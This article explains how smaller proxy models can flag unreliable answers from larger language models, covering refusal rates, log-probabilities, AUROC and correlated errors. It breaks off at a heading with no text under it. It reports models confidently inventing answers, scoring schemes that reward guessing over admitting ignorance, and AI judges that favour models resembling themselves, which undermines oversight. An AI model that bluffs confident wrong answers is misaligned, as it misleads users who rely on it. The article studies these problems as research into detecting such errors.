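# Using smaller language models to detect unreliable answers from larger models

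## The detection problem and the terms it uses

A large language model writes text by predicting it one piece at a time, and this process produces wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Detecting unreliable answers means estimating which ones are likely to be wrong without looking up the truth. One approach gives part of this work to a second model that is smaller and cheaper to run. The *larger model* is the one whose answers need checking, and the *proxy model* is the smaller one, which provides signals for judging those answers. A *flag* is a warning that an answer is probably wrong.

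A wrong answer from a language model can be hard to recognize. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" and reported the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek expanded the letters as "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and nothing in the wording of any one answer would have warned a reader.

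Suppose the reader has only the GPT-5 answer and a laptop running a small open model, one whose weights anyone can download. The small model very probably cannot expand PGGB either, but it might still help. It might answer "I don't know" to the same question, and it might assign a very low probability to the words "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" when given them to read. Whether such outputs provide any information about the larger model's answer is an open question.

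### Right, wrong and refused

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) lists three possible outcomes for a question with a single right answer: accurate responses, errors and abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions, illustrates them with a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The reference answer is 24.8. A model that answers 28.0 is wrong, and a model that says it cannot give the exact value without checking a table has refused. Refusal here always means declining for lack of knowledge, not on safety or copyright grounds. The benchmark grades "25" as partially correct, a fourth class that the designer of a detector has to count as either right or wrong.

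A wrong answer does more harm than a refusal, because the reader does not know that another search is necessary. OpenAI's guidance to its models, as Kalai and colleagues summarize it, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but assigns no scores. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model that is right with probability *p* then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* from answering, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. Most benchmarks have no penalty, so any chance of being right makes guessing better than refusing. The right value of *L* depends on the use, since an invented capacity limit for an elevator does more harm than an invented acronym.

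Accuracy alone does not distinguish wrong answers from refusals. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that o4-mini answered 24% correctly, answered 75% wrongly and refused 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, answered 26% wrongly and refused 52%. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, it scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. The share of wrong answers is the *base rate of error* that any detector starts from. Jackson and colleagues define the *hallucination rate* as the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model did not get right, which is 75 out of 76 (99%) for o4-mini and 26 out of 78 (33%) for gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI uses the same term for the share of wrong answers among all questions, so hallucination rates from different sources may not be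 comparable.

### Tokens, log-probabilities and entropy

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. The *log-probability* of a token is the logarithm of its probability. It is zero if the token is certain and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. *Entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are across all the tokens at a position. Its formula is $H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it.

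Take the question of what year the United States entered the Second World War. Suppose that each year is one token and that only three years receive any probability. With invented figures for two models, and natural logarithms:

| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.08 |

If each model picks its most likely token, both correctly answer 1941. The log-probability of that token is −0.11 for model A and −0.92 for model B. Three equally likely years would give an entropy of 1.10, so model B is close to guessing at random.

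Most answers have several tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it, so the log-probabilities add up. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 make an answer with probability 0.36 and log-probability −1.02. Longer answers tend to score lower simply because they are longer, so researchers often divide the log-probability by the number of tokens (here, −0.34 per token). An answer's probability also depends on its wording. A model may assign almost all its probability to the right year but split it between "1941" and "December 1941".

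Anyone who runs an open model can read all of these values, but users of commercial models often cannot. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) noted that in November 2023 neither GPT-4 nor Claude-v1.3 exposed its probabilities. Access has since varied by model and interface. Interfaces that do return probabilities typically stop at the 20 most likely tokens per position, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), so users can only approximate the entropy. One developer quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, but others there obtained partial log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4, in at least some cases with reasoning switched off. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of Google's Gemini interface reports that they could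 not get log-probabilities from gemini-2.0-flash either.

Providers most likely hide detailed probabilities to prevent copying, since these are good material for training an imitation of the model. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, conclude that showing only the top scores limits how exactly an outsider can reconstruct the model's probabilities but does not by itself stop the outsider from copying its abilities. Another risk, which *Beyond Indistinguishability* sets out to measure, is that users may extract protected text from the training data. These are possible reasons, and developers on OpenAI's forum are guessing at the company's actual ones. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one developer suggests that log-probabilities had already required special handling to conceal internal control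 tokens.

### Confident errors

Even full access to the larger model's probabilities would not establish whether an answer is wrong, because they measure uncertainty, which is different from error. Sometimes the two occur together. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A model that spreads its probability over many dates has high entropy, and repeated sampling reveals that spread even when the interface hides the probabilities.

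In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) contrast this kind of ignorance with the *confident error*, a wrong answer to which the model assigns nearly all its probability. If model A's probabilities were swapped, so that 1942 had 0.90 and 1941 had 0.08, its answer would be wrong. The entropy would still be 0.38, because it depends only on the probabilities and not on the years they belong to. The log-probability of the chosen token would also be unchanged, so a detector that uses only these values could not distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

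A model's own uncertainty cannot expose an error that its probabilities favor, even if the model is well calibrated. A calibrated model is right on about 90% of the answers to which it gives 90% confidence, but that figure does not identify which answers are wrong. The model's uncertainty is still a reasonable guide to which questions it lacks the information to answer.

A model can be confidently wrong without guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points to TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which models repeat common human misconceptions. A model can assign a misconception as high a probability as a fact if the misconception is common in its training text. The paper also warns that some apparent errors are grading errors, because a test that requires an exact match marks a valid answer wrong if it is missing from the list of accepted answers. If a detector rates that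 answer as reliable, the evaluation wrongly counts the rating as a mistake.

Detecting a confident error calls for a check from outside the model that made it. In Gorbett and Jana's illustration, Llama-3-8B answers the war question with 1942, and a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, assigns a low probability to that token. This works only if the second model does not share the mistake. The two models are roughly the same size, so the example does not show that a weaker model could do the same.

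### Scoring a detector

A given signal will reveal some errors and miss others. The usual measure of how well it separates wrong answers from right ones is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one.

| Answer | Suspicion score | Outcome |
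|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.6 | right |
| C | 0.4 | wrong |
| D | 0.2 | right |

AUROC is the share of pairs, each matching a wrong answer with a right one, in which the wrong answer gets the higher score. A tie counts as half. In the example, wrong answer A scores higher than both right answers, B and D, while wrong answer C scores higher than D but lower than B. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a detector that ranks every wrong answer above every right one reaches 1. AUROC also equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged as the threshold for a flag moves from strict to lenient.

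AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all four by ten would leave it at 0.75, so it does not show where to set the threshold. It also does not measure calibration. Half of these answers are wrong, so a detector that assigned 0.5 to every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but it would have an AUROC of 0.5 and be useless for deciding which answers to check. Shrivastava and colleagues make this point about calibration and focus on ranking measures for that reason.

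Their main measure has the confusingly similar name AUC. It is the average accuracy on the accepted answers as *coverage*, the share of answers accepted without a flag, rises from almost zero to 100%. In the example, accuracy is 1 for the least suspect answer alone, 1/2 for the least suspect two, 2/3 for the least suspect three and 1/2 for all four, which averages to 0.67. The same detector scores 0.75 on the same answers by the other measure. Random scores would give an AUC equal to the larger model's accuracy, so for a model that is right nine times in ten, an AUC of 0.90 is no better than chance.

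### Three ways to use a proxy model

The simplest way to use a proxy model is to give it only the question. Shrivastava and colleagues proposed this for closed models. The user receives GPT-4's answer, along with a confidence score equal to the probability that Llama 2, an open model from Meta, gave to its own answer, which may differ from GPT-4's. A refusal by the proxy can also be used as a signal. This kind of *question-level signal* can mark a question as hard, but it cannot separate a good answer to that question from a bad one, since it would be the same whatever GPT-4 had written.

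An *answer-level signal* requires the proxy to process the larger model's answer. Gorbett and Jana join the question and the answer into one text, run the second model over it once, and record the probability of each token in the answer. The second model generates no text, which keeps computation low. In the PGGB case, this would give a probability for each token of "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". A variant asks the second model whether the answer is correct and records the probability of "Yes". Answer-level signals can distinguish between two answers to the same question. However, token probabilities can mislead when an answer is correct but the proxy merely assigns more probability to another phrasing.

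Unlike the previous two procedures, training a proxy on past errors requires graded answers. A developer collects questions that the larger model has already answered, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains a small model to predict the mark. An *assessor* is a model trained to predict whether another model will succeed on a given question. A trained verifier also reads the proposed solution and scores it. Routers use similar predictions to decide which of several models should receive a question. A proxy trained on one model's errors may not work well for the model that replaces it.

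### What "smaller" means

A "smaller" model can have fewer parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts), a lower price, or lower accuracy. Most discussions treat these as the same, but a model can be smaller in one sense and not in another. Providers rarely publish parameter counts for commercial models, so outsiders often infer size from price. Price per token is an imperfect guide to cost, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run if it writes a long chain of reasoning before each answer. Jackson and colleagues therefore report the total cost of running each model on the benchmark.

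Parameter count does not reliably predict accuracy. In Gorbett and Jana's paper, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 both have 7 billion parameters, but on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, one answers 56% of questions correctly and the other 72%. Llama-3-8B is more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions without a supporting passage (67% to 59%) but less accurate on school mathematics (61% to 90%). When the trivia questions come with a supporting passage, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scores higher than one with 8 billion (55% to 43%). The *capability gap*, the difference in accuracy between two models on the same questions, therefore depends on both the models and the questions, and cannot be inferred from parameter counts.

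Willingness to refuse is also a separate matter. Jackson and colleagues group Claude 4.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model, with Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, because both had comparatively low accuracy and low hallucination rates. Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest.

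## Why smaller and larger models differ in refusing hard questions

A proxy model's refusal is a useful warning only if the model refuses hard questions and answers easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, suggested that smaller and older models hold back more often than larger ones. It compared successive models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging data, and sorted each response into correct, incorrect or avoidant. Larger models, and models with more training in following instructions, gave more correct answers but avoided far fewer questions, so wrong answers made up a growing share of the responses that were not correct. Many of the errors looked sensible, and human checkers often missed them.

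In that study, avoidance includes evasive or off-topic text as well as explicit refusals such as "I don't know". A model trained only to continue text may respond to a sum by writing more sums, which counts as avoidance even though the model has not detected a gap in its knowledge. Instruction training removes many of these off-topic responses, so part of the fall in avoidance may come from models following instructions better rather than being less cautious. In the GPT family, size and instruction training also increased together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

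### Accuracy follows size, but the hallucination rate does not

On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues gave each model questions without any search tool and told it that admitting ignorance was better than a wrong answer. Among open models, whose parameter counts are public, the larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, achieved a better net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) than other models of comparable or larger size. Llama 3.1 405B did better than larger variants of Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, because its hallucination rate was only 51%. General ability did not reliably predict performance either, since gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax M2 scored well on a broad index of reasoning and coding tests but guessed too often to do well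 on AA-Omniscience.

Hallucination rates are easy to misread because they exclude the questions that the model answered correctly. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (in its high-effort setting) both answered 39% of the questions correctly, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Each failed to give a correct answer to the other 61%, so Grok 4 answered 39% of all questions wrongly (64% of 61%) and GPT-5 answered 49% wrongly (81% of 61%).

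The table below does the same for four models. The last column excludes partially correct answers and gives the share of errors among answers that were either right or wrong.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
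| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four models but the highest share of errors in the last column. It refuses most of the questions it cannot answer, but it can answer so few that its errors still outnumber its correct answers. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate and still be unreliable when it does answer. A detector doesn't need to flag refusals, so the last column is close to the base rate of error it would face.

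These figures date from November 2025. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision of the benchmark, removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum effort setting, has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 32% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly.

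Fable 5.1 is more accurate than Carbon, but about a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with about one in fourteen for Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score is not in the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Google and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of these models, so the figures cannot show an effect of size. They do show that, among the best current systems, one model can be more accurate than another but much less cautious.

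### Partial knowledge and the limits of knowledge

OpenAI's 2025 post on hallucination gives one reason why refusing might be easier for a small model. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in that language, whereas a model with some ability has to judge whether it has enough to answer. The post also argues that a model needs much less computation to judge its confidence well than to answer accurately. These arguments suggest that small models can recognize their limits, but the Māori example doesn't measure how often they do.

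How easily a model could recognize a limit also depends on why the answer is missing. The fact may be so obscure that the model did not retain it from training, the event may have happened after the *training cutoff* (the date at which the model's training text ends), or the thing in question may not exist. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has separate tests for some of these cases. One draws its questions from Wikipedia, which was very probably in the training data of most advanced models, so a refusal counts as a failure. Another uses questions about invented things, where refusal is the right response. The paper's example is Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong that a model may still describe as known for its "unique collections".

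Bang and colleagues also distinguish hallucination from factual error. If a model whose training text ends in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, they do not count the answer as a hallucination, because it agrees with the training text, even though it became wrong after the 2024 Paris games. A detector of unreliable answers should flag both kinds of error, since both can mislead a reader. A proxy with the same cutoff date would probably also answer Tokyo.

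Very small models often fail to use the advantage that OpenAI argues they have. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) introduces ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts, 153 concern obscure facts from before the cutoff date, and 488 concern later events. Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, failed on 102 of the obscure questions without refusing any. Asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently gave the wrong name; the winner was Rod Steiger. It also failed on 54 of the questions about well-known facts, again without refusing any.

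All 147 of the model's refusals were on questions about later events, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. The model may therefore have been reacting to the year in the question rather than to a gap in its knowledge. If it were used as a proxy for a larger model, it would flag questions about recent topics but miss those about obscure ones.

An earlier trial with sports questions is closer to the Māori example, since the model appeared to have almost no knowledge of the subject. Qwen3-1.7B refused only three of the 26 questions and answered the other 23 wrongly. One answer was that the Los Angeles Dodgers beat the Chicago Cubs in the 2023 World Series, which the Texas Rangers won. The Dodgers and the Cubs play in the same league, so they cannot meet in a World Series. A model with almost no knowledge of a subject could safely refuse every question about it, but it will not necessarily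 do so.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Models guess even when they are unlikely to be right partly because of how developers score them. If wrong answers aren't penalized, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds even when the model is unsure which of several candidate answers the grader will accept. The expected score for naming the most likely candidate equals that candidate's probability, which is always above zero, the score for a refusal.

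On a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, a model that guesses on 1,000 questions with a 1% chance of being right on each scores about 10 points and makes about 990 errors. A model that refuses all of them scores zero and ranks lower. A developer who uses such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the version that guesses. Jackson and colleagues, following Kalai's argument, expect this to reinforce overconfidence in the last stages of training.

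One benchmark deducts a point for each wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. Most of the 36 models tested in 2025 answered far more often than this threshold justifies, and only 3 had a positive net score. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and taken fourth place. The models were instructed to prefer admitting ignorance, but they were not given the penalty for a wrong answer, so they could not calculate the threshold.

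Because the incentive to guess is the same for models of every size, it can explain why guessing is common, but not why Claude 4.5 Haiku refuses so much more than other models of similar accuracy, or why two small models may behave in opposite ways.

### Post-training and the refusal policy

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples of good responses and on ratings of its own responses. This stage, called *post-training*, can teach a model when to decline to answer. Kazei ran ConfabQA on Qwen3-1.7B, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B to see how much refusal behavior varies between small models.

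| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 30.0% | 31.9% | 30.6% |
| Correct, before the cutoff date | 47.3% | 69.6% | 80.7% |
| Correct, after the cutoff date | 19.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Refused, of failures after the cutoff date | 37.4% | 55.2% | 97.5% |

The three models have almost the same overall accuracy but refuse at very different rates. Among the questions about later events that it could not answer, Llama refused 475 and answered 12 incorrectly, while Qwen refused 147 and answered 246 incorrectly. Parameter counts would not predict this difference, since all three models are very small by current standards.

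The three models have similar total accuracy but differ in how much they know, so the comparison does not control for knowledge. Llama answered 81% of the questions about earlier events correctly, and Qwen only 47%. Llama's total is low because 488 of the 784 questions concern later events, and a model that refused all of those could score no higher than 38%. Qwen gained points on those questions, partly because its training text apparently covered some of the supposedly later events, such as news about OpenAI and SpaceX.

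Llama refuses questions about ordinary facts as well as recent events, while Gemma's refusals seem largely confined to recent events. PopQA turns entries from a public database into simple questions about people, places and works, some famous and some obscure. On a sample of these questions, Llama refused 62.9% of the time and Qwen 1.7%. More than half of Gemma's failures on recent events were refusals, but it refused only a handful of questions on PopQA and a general trivia set.

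Kazei suspects that a stage in Llama 3's post-training is the cause. Meta tested the model's factual knowledge, then trained it on generated refusals to the questions it had answered confidently but wrongly. The technical reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This training teaches a model to refuse on topics where it would otherwise make something up, which could explain the pattern in the table.

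A further experiment makes size a less likely explanation. Kazei trained simple classifiers, known as *probes*, to predict from a model's internal state whether its coming answer would be right, and compared them with classifiers that saw only the text of the question. On PopQA, using the internal state improved prediction by 24.9 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, and 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B, which has more parameters than the Llama model. The gain differed far more between the two model families than between the two Qwen3 models, even though one Qwen3 model is more than twice the size of the other.

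The two families also differ in their training text and design, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of post-training. A clean test would apply two different post-training recipes to the same base model. An automated check of the 400 previously unverified answer keys also found 22 with wrong answers or false premises and 43 that were ambiguous, and Qwen3-1.7B itself graded the responses of all three models. A wrong answer key can change whether an answer is marked correct, but it cannot turn an answer into a refusal. The gap between 147 and 475 refusals is much too wide for occasional grading mistakes to explain.

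### How a model decides between answering and refusing

If post-training sets a refusal policy, some part of the model has to carry it out. Kazei looked for that part in Qwen3-1.7B. A probe found a direction in the model's internal state, just before the first word of its response, that separated upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers. Kazei then pushed that state toward the refusal side on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly. Nearly all of the new responses opened like a refusal, typically with "As of", but only about 30% ended as actual refusals. In the rest, the model opened cautiously but answered anyway.

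Pushing the model in the opposite direction, away from refusal, had a larger effect. It then gave wrong answers to 77% of 30 questions it had previously refused. In most cases, the model had no hidden knowledge for this to bring out. When Kazei pushed the model toward refusal on questions it had answered correctly, it still gave the right fact about half of the time, even when its response opened like a refusal. Whether the model opens with a refusal is therefore at least partly separate from whether it has the fact.

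Models may also differ in what they do by default. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found internal features that mark a refusal but none that mark an invented answer, which suggests that the model answers unless something triggers a refusal. He contrasts this with earlier studies of Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which refusal is the default and recognizing a familiar name suppresses it. Partial knowledge is a particular danger in such models, because recognizing a name may suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the fact in question. Larger models recognize more names, so they may be in this situation more often, although neither study measured that.

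Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer or abstain in ten models from five families, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions, each with answerable and unanswerable items. KUQ includes questions about unsolved problems and future events. SQuAD 2.0 pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer, and MuSiQue requires several steps of reasoning from documents, one of which may be missing.

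Before a model writes its first token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. The researchers made a list of 17 tokens that begin refusals, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear". They then subtracted the highest score on that list from the highest score among all other tokens:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \notin A} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x)$$

Here $z_t(x)$ is the score of token $t$ for question $x$, and $A$ is the list of refusal tokens. A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer, and a negative margin indicates that it is about to refuse. The sign matched the model's behavior in 97.6% of cases. For example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on one unanswerable question and answered it.

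Each component of a model adds to the margin or subtracts from it. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate a dial between off and on, then trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They did this twice, first with a general pressure to turn every dial on and then with a pressure to turn every dial off. Components that stayed off in the first run or on in the second had a real influence on the decision. In the typical model, these were about 5% of components.

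Components that favor answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favor refusing tend to correct them in later layers. The correction is often too weak. On average, the models had a positive margin on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Strengthening the refusal components up to threefold reduced wrongful answers from 30% to 20%, but it also raised wrongful refusals from 32% to 42%. Even a thousandfold increase left many wrongful answers.

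The models nevertheless contained better information than they used. A small classifier that read the contributions of these components chose correctly between answering and refusing 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin. It also reduced wrongful refusals from 32% to 13%. Someone with access to a proxy's internals could therefore get a better refusal signal from them than from its written output. The study covers only questions with no available answer, so it does not show whether the same components act when a model gives a wrong answer to an ordinary factual question.

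### What size alone predicts

The models in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment form five pairs, each with a smaller and a larger member of the same family. The table gives averages over the three question sets. Separation is the margin's AUROC for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. (B stands for billions of parameters.)

| Family | Sizes | Answered, of unanswerable | Refused, of answerable | Separation |
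|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 4B → 9B | 34% → 11% | 27% → 45% | 0.76 → 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B → 12B | 41% → 26% | 25% → 16% | 0.75 → 0.88 |
| Llama 3 | 3B → 8B | 32% → 21% | 39% → 45% | 0.72 → 0.81 |
| Ministral 3 | 3B → 14B | 24% → 36% | 29% → 9% | 0.82 → 0.87 |
| Phi-4 | 4B → 14B | 32% → 16% | 21% → 37% | 0.81 → 0.86 |

In four of the five families, the larger model answered fewer unanswerable questions, contrary to what Zhou's finding about avoidance would suggest. The larger Qwen, Llama and Phi models did so partly because they refused more questions overall, including ones they could have answered. The larger Ministral model refused fewer questions, both answerable and unanswerable. Only the larger Gemma model both answered fewer unanswerable questions and refused fewer answerable ones.

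Larger models were better at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, on average in every family and in 12 of the 15 comparisons on single question sets. However, the threshold for refusing a question rose with size in some families and fell in others. Post-training is the most likely reason for this difference, although the experiment did not vary it.

The table covers models only up to 14 billion parameters, and AA-Omniscience is better evidence for unaided factual recall. Larger models also answered more questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, but their hallucination rates did not change consistently with size. A developer who knows only that a proxy is smaller can expect it to know fewer facts than the larger model and probably to be worse at telling which questions have an answer. The developer cannot infer whether the proxy will refuse or make up an answer when it fails.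 For example, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B are both tiny, but one refused about 37 times as often as the other on PopQA.

A developer can run a short test of the candidate proxy on questions with known answers, counting refusals and wrong answers separately for obscure facts, recent events and things that do not exist. Refusals made up more than a third of Qwen3-1.7B's failures on recent events but none of its failures on older facts, so a single refusal rate would be misleading for a model like this.

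## Choosing a smaller model whose errors are informative

A proxy model's signals are useful only if the questions that are hard for the proxy are also hard for the larger model. But the two models should make different mistakes on those questions, because a proxy that would have given the same wrong answer will probably rate that answer as likely.

### Independent, nested and shared errors

Suppose the larger model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, while the proxy would get 500 wrong. Suppose also, as the best case, that the proxy refuses exactly the 500 questions it would get wrong, and that each refusal flags the larger model's answer.

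If the errors are independent, the proxy fails on half of the questions the larger model got wrong and half of those it got right. The flags cover 100 wrong answers and 400 right ones. The AUROC is 0.5, and 20% of the flagged answers are wrong, which is the base rate of error, so checking the flagged answers would find mistakes no faster than checking answers at random.

The errors are nested if the proxy also gets wrong all 200 questions that the larger model gets wrong. The 500 flags then cover every wrong answer and 300 right ones, so 40% of the flagged answers are wrong. Each wrong answer outranks the 500 unflagged right answers and ties with the 300 flagged ones. Counting ties as half gives 650 out of 800, an AUROC of about 0.81.

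A proxy that is too weak separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, even if its errors include all of the larger model's. A proxy that failed on all 1,000 questions would flag every answer and have an AUROC of 0.5. If it failed on only 250, including all 200 that the larger model got wrong, 80% of its flags would be correct and its AUROC would be 0.97.

In practice, the larger model's errors probably overlap only partly with the proxy's. Shrivastava and colleagues found that Llama 2's confidence helped to predict GPT-4's errors, which requires some overlap. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) showed that the overlap can be incomplete by comparing large and small versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, on three sentence-classification tasks. The large version was 2% to 10% more accurate overall, but it was worse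 than the smallest one on at least 1% to 4% of individual items, even after the researchers allowed for random variation between training runs. If 30 of the 200 errors in the example were on questions the proxy answers correctly, its refusals could catch at most 170 errors.

So far, it hasn't mattered which wrong answer the proxy would have given, but it matters a great deal for an answer-level signal. The simplest such signal flags each question where the proxy's answer differs from the larger model's. The table compares this signal with the refusal flag on the same 1,000 questions.

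| Errors | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | AUROC, refusal flag | AUROC, disagreement flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | never | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Independent | 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Nested | never | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Nested | 60% | 0.81 | 0.51 |

In the last row, the two models give the same wrong answer 120 times, so disagreement flags only 80 of the 200 wrong answers, along with 300 right ones. This is barely better than chance. The refusal flag stays at 0.81 only because the example assumes the proxy recognizes all of its own errors. When a misconception is widespread, a real proxy would often be as confident as the larger model and would not refuse.

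### How often models give the same wrong answer

The 60% in the table is an average measured in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some of this agreement may only mean that one wrong option is more plausible than the others, but a proxy that chooses the same wrong option as the larger model still doesn't help detect the error.

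Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict agreement. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. It fell by about 2 points for each standard deviation of difference in size. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. These results favor a small proxy from another developer, although the effects are modest compared with average agreement.

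Models from different developers can make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Checking one model's answers against the other's would have caught almost none of these errors.

Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, treating their answers as the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because errors they shared with it counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge marked their right answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A proxy is normally the weaker model, so it will tend to raise too many false alarms. With nested errors and 60% agreement, the proxy in the example would estimate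 the larger model's accuracy at 62% instead of 80%.

The problem remains if, instead of comparing two models' answers, we ask one model to judge the other's. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

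Judges still preferred models similar to themselves after the researchers controlled for accuracy, and the preference was stronger in small judges. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received was 0.65 when the judge was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 0.45 when it was the version with 70 billion. In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A small judge may therefore share fewer errors with a large model than another large model would, but its scores may be more biased by the similarity that remains.

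### Agreement about things that do not exist

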